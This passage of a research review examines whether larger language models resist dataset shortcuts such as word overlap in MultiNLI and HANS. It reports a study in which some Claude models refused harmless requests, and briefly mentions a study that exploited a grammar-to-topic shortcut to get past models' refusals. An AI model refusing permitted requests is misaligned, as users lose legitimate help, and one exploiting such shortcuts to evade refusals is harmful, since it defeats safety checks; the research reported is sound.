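| RoBERTa-base | 86.3 | 57.2 | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 | 75.9 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

RoBERTa-large kept most of its robustness with frozen weights, while BERT-large and RoBERTa-base lost about two thirds of their margin over 50%. Freezing the weights shrank BERT-large's lead over BERT-base from 18 points to 6 but widened RoBERTa-large's lead over RoBERTa-base from 7 points to 19, so neither the counterexample nor the pretraining explanation predicts the whole table. The results suggest that RoBERTa-large already has most of what it needs for HANS, while the weaker models have to change their pretrained weights to do well on it. The adapters were trained on all of MultiNLI, including the counterexamples,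 so the 75.9% doesn't show whether RoBERTa-large needs them.

A stricter form of freezing trains only the output layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this on MultiNLI's negation groups, training the output layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 37.4% for BERT-base and 34.4% for BERT-large, little better than guessing among three labels. DeBERTa, a stronger model, reached 58.5% in its base version and 61.8% in its large one. Fine-tuning the whole network before training the output layer raised all four scores to between 73.8% and 84.8%, and BERT-large then led BERT-base by 2.8 points.

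So BERT-large's pretrained features gave a simple output layer no advantage. The advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. If the pretrained model already had one, it lay in how readily the weights could adapt to the task.

### Are larger models just better at the task?

The general-skill explanation is the simplest of the four, and it has good evidence from image models. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on satellite images and 40 on chest X-rays. After they retrained the output layers on balanced data, worst-group accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. The type of network made no visible difference. Without the retraining, the relationship was weaker. Many Waterbirds models had worst-group accuracy of about 20%, whatever their overall accuracy.

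On the negation shortcut in MultiNLI, general skill at the task seems to explain most of the larger models' advantage. With balanced output layers, BERT-large beat BERT-base by 2.8 points in worst-group accuracy and 2.3 points in ordinary accuracy. DeBERTa-large beat DeBERTa-base by 2.5 and 1.3 points.

Word overlap is different, because in-distribution accuracy can't account for how much one model's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs can change. Bandel and colleagues found almost the same MultiNLI accuracy for BERT-large after six passes and RoBERTa-base after one (85.8% and 85.9%), but the models got 68.0% and 9.7% of the non-entailment pairs right. Over five more passes, RoBERTa-base gained 1.2 points on MultiNLI and 67 points on those pairs, with almost no loss on the entailment pairs. The deletion by Reif and Schwartz likewise greatly reduced RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the non-entailment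 pairs and hardly changed its MultiNLI score.

Pretraining may still limit how well a model can do once it stops following the shortcut. RoBERTa-large after one pass of fine-tuning and RoBERTa-base after six had similar accuracy on MultiNLI (87.8% and 87.1%) and fairly close accuracy on the non-entailment pairs (81.4% and 76.8%). This is a single comparison between models with different amounts of fine-tuning, but it suggests that size adds little beyond general skill and faster learning.

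*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. It uses a simple mathematical model and tests on synthetic and natural data to derive a rule of thumb that pretraining helps when test inputs lie outside the range of the training data, but does not correct biases within that data. HANS may involve both problems, since its template sentences look little like the letters, novels and phone calls in MultiNLI. The Quora part of PAWS shares its vocabulary and subjects with the training data, so bias is most of the problem there. That could explain the lack of gain on PAWS, although its longer, more nested sentences could also explain it.

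## Does the explanation hold for today's large language models?

The counterexample explanation concerns fine-tuning data, but many people now prompt language models instead of fine-tuning them on the task. They write an instruction, sometimes add a few solved examples, and read off the answer. This leaves no training set for the task in which researchers could count or delete counterexamples. Any counterexamples that matter must be in the pretraining text, the prompt, or the instruction data, which consists of sample requests with good answers that developers train a model on after pretraining.

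Counterexamples are hardest to study in pretraining text. Ordinary text has no entailment labels, so it is unclear what would count as a counterexample, and measuring the effect of deleting some would mean pretraining the model again. Researchers can still test other parts of the explanation. They can fine-tune a current model on MultiNLI and vary the counterexamples, as they did with BERT. They can also put counterexamples into the prompt, or plant a shortcut in artificial pretraining text for a small model. If the developers have published the pretraining text, researchers can search it for a benchmark's sentences.

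### Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on MultiNLI

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on only 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. Both models have about twenty times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They also merged the neutral and contradiction labels, so the MultiNLI scores below are for an easier task than the three-way classification used to score BERT and RoBERTa. All figures are percentages.

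| Model | Training | MultiNLI, two labels | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rule stated with each example | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right and wrong rules contrasted | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Rule stated with each example | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
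| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right and wrong rules contrasted | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

A random sample of this size would contain only about two strict counterexamples, yet the two models got 39% and 45% of the misleading pairs right after ordinary training. Bhargava and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, trained on about as many random pairs, got only about 15% right. The newer models therefore seem to have already learned more of what HANS requires before this training, perhaps from pretraining or from instruction data, which can include inference tasks. The comparison is rough because the training methods also differed.

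Both models still followed the shortcut on more than half of the misleading pairs. RoBERTa-large gets roughly 54% to 60% of them right when it trains on all of MultiNLI. So a large pretrained model with almost no counterexamples does worse than a much smaller one with several hundred.

The last row for each model shows an attempt to replace counterexamples with a written description of the rule. Gao and colleagues train on each example three times over, once as it is, once after a statement of the right rule ("do not predict entailment merely because the hypothesis words appear in the premise") and once after a statement of the wrong one. The combined loss is

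L = L₀ + λ (L₊ − γ L₋)

where L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses in the three cases, and λ and γ are weights. The minus sign rewards the model for finding the correct label less likely when the prompt recommends the shortcut. This raised accuracy on the non-entailment pairs by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, with hardly any loss on the entailment pairs and no such statement in the test prompts.

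Gao and colleagues also ran a test with no counterexamples. They gave Llama 200 sums in which the answer was both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. On new items where the two rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Nothing in the data favoured either rule, so the preference must have come from the model or from the way the researchers wrote the numbers (the first in Chinese numerals, the second in English words).

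In a third test, the model relied on the shortcut even though counterexamples were common. Llama learned to choose among five diagnoses from 200 clinical cases, half of which included an early suggestion that was right 70% of the time. About 30 cases, or 15% of the data, therefore contradicted the rule "accept the suggestion". That is about eighty times the share of counterexamples in MultiNLI. Accuracy on new cases was 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. However, 30 cases may be too few to teach a skill as hard as diagnosis.

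Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used much more of MultiNLI, fine-tuning versions of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 to 391,722 pairs. In the largest set, they counted 2,139 full-overlap entailment pairs and 241 counterexamples, close to McCoy and colleagues' counts. They then used another copy of Llama-2-7B to generate 1.8 million new pairs, and trained each fine-tuned model further on either a sample of these or more MultiNLI pairs.

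Counterexamples were twice as common in the generated pairs as in MultiNLI (0.12% against 0.06%), but the share of supporting pairs more than doubled, so the overlap rule was right slightly more often (91.7% against 89.9%). In most settings, the generated pairs improved performance on HANS less than the MultiNLI pairs did, or reduced it more. Doubling the rate of counterexamples was evidently not enough to make a 7-billion-parameter model more robust, though some of the generated labels may have been wrong, since Zhang and Pavlick did not filter them.

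They also built training sets in which every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. As training on these sets continued, accuracy on the non-entailment lexical-overlap pairs of HANS fell towards zero. This is a harsher test than deleting MultiNLI's counterexamples, because here the overlap rule perfectly separates entailment from everything else. Still, it shows that a model of this size can also learn the shortcut.

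### Prompting without task training

In 2025, Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge, "yes" or "no", whether each HANS hypothesis follows from its premise. It scored 82% without solved examples in the prompt, compared with 77% to 80% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and 76% for McCoy and colleagues' crowdworkers.

GPT-4o's overall score doesn't show its accuracy on non-entailment pairs, but that accuracy was between about 64% and 90% when the model saw only the plain sentences. It made about 5,400 errors, so even if all of them were on the 15,000 non-entailment pairs, it got about 64% of those right. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times and its score rose to 87%, a gain of about 1,500 correct answers. Nearly all the extra "no" answers must therefore have been on non-entailment pairs. This means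 that without the graphs, GPT-4o had wrongly answered "yes" to at least a tenth of the non-entailment pairs, so its accuracy on them was at most about 90%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large models, several of them released in 2026, on a different MultiNLI shortcut, guessing the label from cues in the hypothesis such as negation words. The researchers deleted every noun from both sentences, which destroys much of the meaning but keeps words such as "not" and "never". They then measured how much of the model's above-chance accuracy remained:

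R = 100 × (s_deleted − c) / (s_intact − c)

Here s is the accuracy with or without the deletion, and c is the accuracy of guessing. For comparison, they ran the same test on ANLI, a benchmark whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models and so left fewer cues.

| Model | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | R, MultiNLI | ANLI accuracy (%) | R, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
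| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The two OLMo models give the cleanest comparison of size because they share their pretraining data. The larger one scores ten points higher on intact ANLI pairs, but both keep about the same share of their MultiNLI accuracy when the nouns are removed. Both are base models, without instruction tuning, and both label MultiNLI pairs about as well as a RoBERTa model trained on the task.

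The researchers also searched a public collection of pretraining text from the previous generation of OLMo for the benchmarks' sentences. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses in either benchmark. Models did not hold up better after deletions on items whose premises appeared in the collection. The same kind of search could look for MultiNLI's counterexamples, but short ones would be a problem. The search counts a sentence as found only if at least 13 consecutive words match, and a counterexample as short as "I care" would appear in any large collection by chance.

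To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on hypotheses in MultiNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on hypotheses written to avoid the usual cues (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the hypotheses written to avoid those cues.

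So current models can still use the cues, but they do not depend on them when the sentences are intact, since all eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the cue-free items correctly. Damaged sentences are also harder to score. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MultiNLI pairs, and its R would be 22 instead of 49 without a correction for this preference.

Grok 4.7, the only model in the test that reasons before it answers, kept nearly equal shares on MultiNLI and ANLI. Its results cover only the first 400 items of each benchmark, without the correction. On the new MultiNLI-style items, it too lost far less accuracy on those whose label a simple classifier could guess from the hypothesis alone (a difference of 22.7 points). Reasoning may weaken the shortcut but does not seem to remove it.

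### Word overlap in the models' representations

Prompted answers reveal little about whether word overlap still shapes what happens inside a model. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured this directly in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which developers train to place sentences with similar meanings close together. They compared an original sentence a, a paraphrase p and a distractor q that shares most of a's words but not its meaning. A layer passes if its representations satisfy

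dist(a, p) < min{ dist(a, q), dist(p, q) }

so that the paraphrase lies closer to the original than the distractor lies to either.

Failures occurred throughout the network but less often in later layers. Instruction-tuned models did about as well as their base versions up to the middle layers and better after that. The embedding models passed almost every time when the distractor named a different person or thing. They often failed when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did something to whom. Many HANS pairs also test who did something to whom.

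This does not mean the models answer questions by word overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues found that BERT classifies misleading pairs correctly by using attention heads that match repeated words, so a model can represent overlap strongly and still reason correctly from it. Rizwan and colleagues also did not compare model sizes within a family. Their results are evidence that neither instruction tuning nor training on sentence similarity erases information about overlap, so models could still use it as a shortcut.

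### Counterexamples in the prompt

Counterexamples can also appear in a prompt, where the researcher controls all of them. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested GPT-3 models on prompts with 16 solved examples that fitted both the intended rule and a shortcut, so no prompt contained a counterexample. On MultiNLI items where the rule and the shortcut gave different answers, the base model davinci followed the shortcut, word overlap, 69.5% of the time, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 followed it 39.2% of the time. A model with no preference would follow it 50% of the time.

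The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the intended rule. In one approach, they replaced half of the 16 examples with counterexamples to the shortcut. In others, they left the examples ambiguous and changed the wording of the prompt. The table shows how often the models followed the intended rule, averaged over shortcuts in inference, question answering and toxicity detection.

| Prompt | davinci (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) |
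|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5 | 59.1 |
| Half of the examples are counterexamples | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Instruction naming the rule | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Short explanation after each example | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Meaningful words as labels | 51.4 | 66.2 |

Even when counterexamples made up half of the prompt, the base model only got as far as having almost no preference. For the instruction-tuned model, one sentence describing the rule worked better than eight counterexamples. *Measuring Inductive Biases* suggests that prompted models may partly recognise a task they already know instead of learning it from the examples. If so, counterexamples work differently in prompts than in fine-tuning data, and their failure in prompts does not refute the explanation for fine-tuning.

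The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size, because smaller GPT-3 models often did no better than guessing on inference. But *Measuring Inductive Biases* cites two 2023 papers in which models learned from examples with flipped labels, and the ability to override what pretraining suggests emerged as models got larger. This is the closest parallel in prompting to a larger model learning more from counterexamples.

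Results with other prompts are less encouraging. GPT-4o's score on HANS stayed at 82% when Min and colleagues added five solved HANS examples to the prompt, about half of which were probably non-entailment pairs. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of solved examples while keeping the answers correct. Accuracy on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems often fell, especially for smaller models and when more of the examples were altered. An unusual but correct example can therefore mislead a model.

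### A planted shortcut at several sizes

Researchers can control the shortcut from the start by pretraining a model on artificial text. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a surname, a birth city, an employer and other attributes. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise it was random. At ρ = 0.9, about a tenth of the people were counterexamples. The researchers pretrained networks on 50 short texts about each of 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions and to reply "I don't know" about people who had not appeared in the texts.

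As ρ rose, the networks answered fewer questions correctly about people they had seen, and they refused less often when asked about people they had not seen. Performance worsened similarly in networks from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so a tenfold increase in size didn't help. Size also didn't help Pham and colleagues' image models and BERTs when they were trained from random weights, as these networks were.

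The study is weak evidence against the counterexample explanation, though, because its counterexamples don't follow a rule that a model could learn. A model can work out the correct answer to a HANS pair from grammar, but when a new person breaks the surname pattern, their name gives no clue to their birth city, so each exception has to be memorized separately. In a more detailed run with a medium-sized network, the accuracy lost on familiar people also came almost entirely from answering "I don't know" too often, rather than from following the surname.

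Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished models, including GPT-5, on a set of factual questions. The more often the terms in a question and the model's answer occurred together on Wikipedia, the more confident the model was, even when it was wrong. When asked which society elected a certain computer scientist in 2020, one model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which is much less closely associated with the phrase "computer scientist". The researchers did not control these associations, so they can't show that the associations caused the errors.

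### Fine-tuning against many shortcuts at once

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts that models learn in ordinary pretraining. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human annotators narrowed these down to errors that a misleading feature seemed to cause, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was 30 percentage points less accurate with the feature.

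All 15 vision-language models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the 124 original images, and the best scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. Choosing the images from GPT-4o's errors exaggerates the gap for that model, but the other models also did badly.

Larger models did better only in some cases. Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters beat the 11-billion version on ordinary questions (78.2% against 73.1%) but did worse on the generated images with misleading features (38.1% against 42.6%). The 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen2.5-VL were level on those images, while GPT-4o scored twice as high as its smaller version, GPT-4o mini (47.0% against 23.4%). The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best, at about 50%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score by 5.5 points, and warning it about misleading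 features raised it by 15.2.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others. The table gives percent accuracy on original images with shortcuts absent from the training data, and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, new shortcuts | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, new shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
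| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading images | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated and ordinary, mixed | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

They also varied the share of misleading images from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps. As the share increased, accuracy on new shortcuts rose in both models, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

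The models also improved on shortcuts they had not trained on, a broader gain than BERT's improvement on new HANS templates. Yang and colleagues think that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because it had partly depended on shortcuts. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That answer was wrong in all the misleading images, so avoiding it would help on any new shortcut but hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The two fine-tuned models are too close in size to show whether a larger one learns more from the same images. The smallest non-zero share of misleading images, 20%, is also about a hundred times the share of counterexamples in MultiNLI.

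## What does this imply for the claim that scale brings robustness?

The claim that scale brings robustness may refer to shortcuts that researchers already know about and that have counterexamples in the training data, such as word overlap in MultiNLI, to shortcuts nobody has looked for yet, or to shortcuts with no counterexamples in the training data. The counterexample explanation predicts that larger pretrained models do better wherever the data contain enough counterexamples, whether or not anyone has noticed the shortcut, and no better where the data contain none.

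### Known shortcuts with counterexamples in the data

The evidence for scale is strongest here. Larger pretrained models did better on HANS and on the negation groups of MultiNLI, and results on question answering were similar. *Think Twice* (2023) measured how much models relied on several known shortcuts, mostly after fine-tuning on SQuAD. More pretraining data and more parameters generally lowered that reliance, though RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-base were exceptions on a shortcut based on answer length. Of two models trained on many tasks at once, Flan-T5 relied on the shortcuts little more than people do, while T0 relied on them more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD.

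The gain from scale also depends on the counterexamples. Larger models hardly improved on the Quora part of PAWS, where the training data have few counterexamples and the sentences are hard. Size did not help at all against Wang and colleagues' planted surname correlation, whose exceptions followed no learnable rule.

HANS allows a check within a single dataset. If models learn from counterexamples, they should do best on its lexical-overlap category, because 85% of the 727 counterexamples that Tu and colleagues counted in MultiNLI are of that type. The table shows accuracy in percent on entailment and non-entailment pairs combined.

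| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MultiNLI only | 75.8 | 59.1 | 52.7 |
| BERT-base, several tasks | 89.5 | 61.9 | 53.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, MultiNLI only | 88.5 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, several tasks | 90.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 |

RoBERTa-base and BERT-base both score highest on lexical overlap, and their scores put the three categories in the same order. This could be because both models learn from counterexamples or because lexical overlap is the easiest category. It doesn't show that RoBERTa-base learns more from each counterexample.

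Whether RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT-base is concentrated on lexical overlap depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, the lead is nearly the same in all three categories. As a share of BERT-base's errors, it is about 52% on lexical overlap, 27% on constituents and 24% on subsequences. The second measure fits the counterexample explanation better, but the theory does not determine which measure to use.

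The multi-task results are more informative. With extra datasets, BERT-base caught up with RoBERTa-base on lexical overlap but stayed 8 points behind on constituents and 11 behind on subsequences. The extra data included about 60,000 PAWS pairs, many of them made by swapping words, so they mostly added lexical-overlap examples. Leaving PAWS out lowered BERT-base's overall HANS score by 3.6 points. More data of the right kind made up for weaker pretraining on lexical overlap. RoBERTa-base kept its lead in the other two categories, which have only about 110 strict counterexamples between them. It may need very few counterexamples, or it may have learned to handle clauses better in pretraining.

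### Shortcuts nobody has looked for

Researchers can't count the counterexamples to a shortcut that they have not identified, so here the counterexample explanation gives no definite prediction. There are certainly plenty of candidates. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, tested every word in SNLI for a correlation with the labels. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those examples have a given label, the test statistic is

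z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where p₀ is 1/3, the share expected by chance with three labels. Suppose that 36% of the examples containing some word are neutral. With 100 occurrences, z is about 0.6, which is nothing unusual. With 10,000 occurrences, z is about 5.7, which passes even their strict threshold of about 5 for a vocabulary of 28,000 words. Larger datasets therefore contain more correlations that a model could detect, even if the people who write the examples are no more biased than before.

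Many words passed the test, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", the strongest signs of a neutral pair, and "there", the strongest sign of entailment. The correlations also affected a fine-tuned ALBERT-base. When Gardner and colleagues gave it a single word as input, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones. Single-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

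A larger model might learn more of these small correlations. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe an arms race in which researchers filter the easy examples out of a benchmark and larger models then solve what remains. Accuracy rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, and from 79% to 90% on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande. They suspect that the larger models found subtler shortcuts, but scores would also rise if the models had become better at language, and we can't tell which happened from the scores alone. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of prompted models, also lists model size as one of three causes of shortcut learning, along with training and skewed examples.

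Searching finished models for shortcuts is more direct. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* with an automatic tool that starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user without reason. The tool picks up to five attributes of a prompt, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has them. The target model answers, and another language model scores the answer for the failure from 0 to 100. Attributes that appear in high-scoring prompts become more likely to be picked in the next round.

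The tool found failures in every model they tested. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The table shows the percentage of the tool's 75 final outputs that were failures for the three Claude 4.5 models, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Unwarranted contradiction | Refusing a harmless request |
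|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 91 | 39 | 100 |
| Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |

Compared with the other two models, the largest contradicted users and refused requests much less often but wrote unneeded code more often. These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often ordinary users encounter the failures, and the three models also differ in their training. The failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the best 45 prompts 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, and the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent.

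Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in Tülu 3, an open model trained on top of Llama 3.1, to patterns in its training data, which its developers published. If the coding examples use unusually formal language, for instance, a model may treat formal language as a request for code. A counterexample would be a formal prompt that calls for ordinary prose. If the data contains none, the counterexample explanation predicts that models of any size will have trouble.

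*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found another unlisted shortcut, a link between a prompt's grammatical form and its subject area. The researchers used it to get around models' refusals, a weakness nobody had reported before. Their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because they could not confirm which data those models had trained on. They also did not test reasoning models. These findings and Yang and colleagues' mixed results for larger vision-language models give little support to the idea that scale protects against shortcuts nobody has listed.

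### Shortcuts with no counterexample

When every training example fits both the shortcut and the intended rule, the data give no reason to prefer either, so the choice depends on what the model brings to fine-tuning. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* proves this for a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight. Starting from initial weights w_init, training ends at

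ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init that the training data do not touch)

where w* depends only on the training data. Take two features, a shortcut x₁ and an intended feature x₂, that are equal in every training example. Each update then changes both weights by the same amount, so training settles their sum and leaves their difference where it started. On a new example where x₁ and x₂ disagree, the difference left over from pretraining decides the answer. A single counterexample is enough to let training change the difference as well. If training then runs to the end, the starting point no longer matters.

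In this model, pretraining matters only where counterexamples are missing, and its effect there may not be good. When Tu and colleagues, and separately Reif and Schwartz, deleted counterexamples, pretrained models of every size tested followed word overlap almost completely. On simpler grammatical features, however, Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base partly preferred the linguistic rule even with no counterexamples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar influence of the starting point in an image experiment. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, mostly followed the true labels when trained to tell cats from dogs, while a network without pretraining mostly followed the shortcut.

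More pretraining can therefore help without counterexamples, but only if it makes the intended feature more prominent than the shortcut. It had not done so for word overlap. Models also don't always learn a single rule. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that models learned a mixture of three shortcuts when each one could answer the training questions.

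*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* offers a way to fit Tu and colleagues' result into its own theory. In its experiment, ImageNet pictures had a colour tint that matched the label in part of the training data and was random in the rest. Pretrained models were hardly more robust than expected from their ordinary accuracy, except when the tint matched the label for 90% of the pictures. The paper's explanation is that pictures with a random tint were then so rare that recognising them took something close to extrapolation, which pretraining helps with. On this view, pretraining gives limited help with rare counterexamples and does not remove the underlying bias in the data.

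### The dispute over cleaning the data

If models learn shortcuts because the training data lacks counterexamples, the obvious response is to add counterexamples or filter out examples that support the shortcut. Tu and colleagues recommend more varied data for this reason. Reif and Schwartz object that cleaning never removes every shortcut and makes the remaining ones harder to find, so a model can score well on a cleaned benchmark while relying on cues that nobody has checked. For evaluation, they instead propose training models mostly on examples that support the shortcuts and testing them on examples that contradict the shortcuts.

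They build on Schwartz and Stanovsky, who use a toy example to argue that balancing the training data can't fully solve the problem of shortcuts. Suppose a training set contains "very good" and "not bad" as positive phrases and "very bad" and "not good" as negative ones. Each of the four words appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing pairs of words would fix that case but not the same problem in longer phrases. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave the model nothing to learn.

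Word overlap has the same problem, because about half of its counterexamples in MultiNLI also fit the dropped-negation shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are worth keeping. Readers assume people are happy to receive a gift unless the context indicates otherwise, and models need such defaults too.

One reply is that most of these correlations are harmless. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive opinions. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, so a model that relies on "pizza" may fail on reviews by customers who dislike it. "Amazing" does express the opinion, yet Gardner and colleagues count both words as spurious. Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein shows that nearly every word will correlate with a label unless negation and sentiment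 are perfectly balanced, even if nobody introduced any bias. Finding a correlation therefore does not prove that a hidden shortcut exists, and researchers need knowledge of the task to identify the harmful correlations. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a related point about features such as negation, which a model needs to get the right answer and should learn to use correctly rather than ignore.

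The other reply is that cleaning the data works, even if only in part. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI filtered to keep examples on which a model's confidence had varied during training. It had far fewer correlated words than a random sample of the same size. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* gives a stronger example from CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. The researchers took photographs of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on just 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and the model also did well on men. A model without pretraining needed many more edited images to reach similar accuracy.

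Reif and Schwartz accept that balancing can improve generalization, and they do not suggest collecting biased data on purpose. They object to what people infer from a test score. Cleaning is a sensible way to train a model that people will use, but a high score after cleaning is poor evidence that scale makes models robust, because the cleaning may explain the score.

### What works when counterexamples are missing

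Standard remedies for shortcuts depend on counterexamples already in the data. Reif and Schwartz tried two of them on the MultiNLI training set after deleting its anti-biased examples. Self-debiasing trains a weak model on 2,000 pairs, then gives less weight to pairs that seem to fit that model's shortcuts. Filtering keeps the third of the examples on which a model's confidence varied most. RoBERTa-large scored 50.5% on the anti-biased test pairs with neither method, 50.7% with self-debiasing and 51.4% with filtering, compared with 71.9% after training on the full data. Results on Quora questions were similar, at 31.3% with neither method, 33.1% with self-debiasing and 32.5% with filtering. Both methods direct the model towards exceptions, but few remained in the training data.

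A model can help find any exceptions that remain in unlabelled data. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) had people next label the examples that models were least certain about. Pretrained models selected informative examples, such as objects on unusual backgrounds, and needed up to five times fewer labels. Models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse.

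Another option leaves the trained model alone and changes its input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, rewrite each test example once for every value of the shortcut, put each version to the model and average the answers:

f(x) = Σ_s w_s · M(x with the shortcut set to s)

M is the model's probability for the positive label, and the weights w_s add up to 1. In one task, the model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence stating the user's opinion. The model judges the same solution with a favourable, an unfavourable and an undecided opinion. In another task, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is gender.

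Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, then tested them on data with the association reversed. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Mathematics | Occupation |
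|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Edited inputs, averaged | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data instead | 0.791 | 0.945 |

These figures come from models trained only on the labels. When the models were also trained to predict the input text, a version of the method scored 0.725 on mathematics and 0.930 on occupation.

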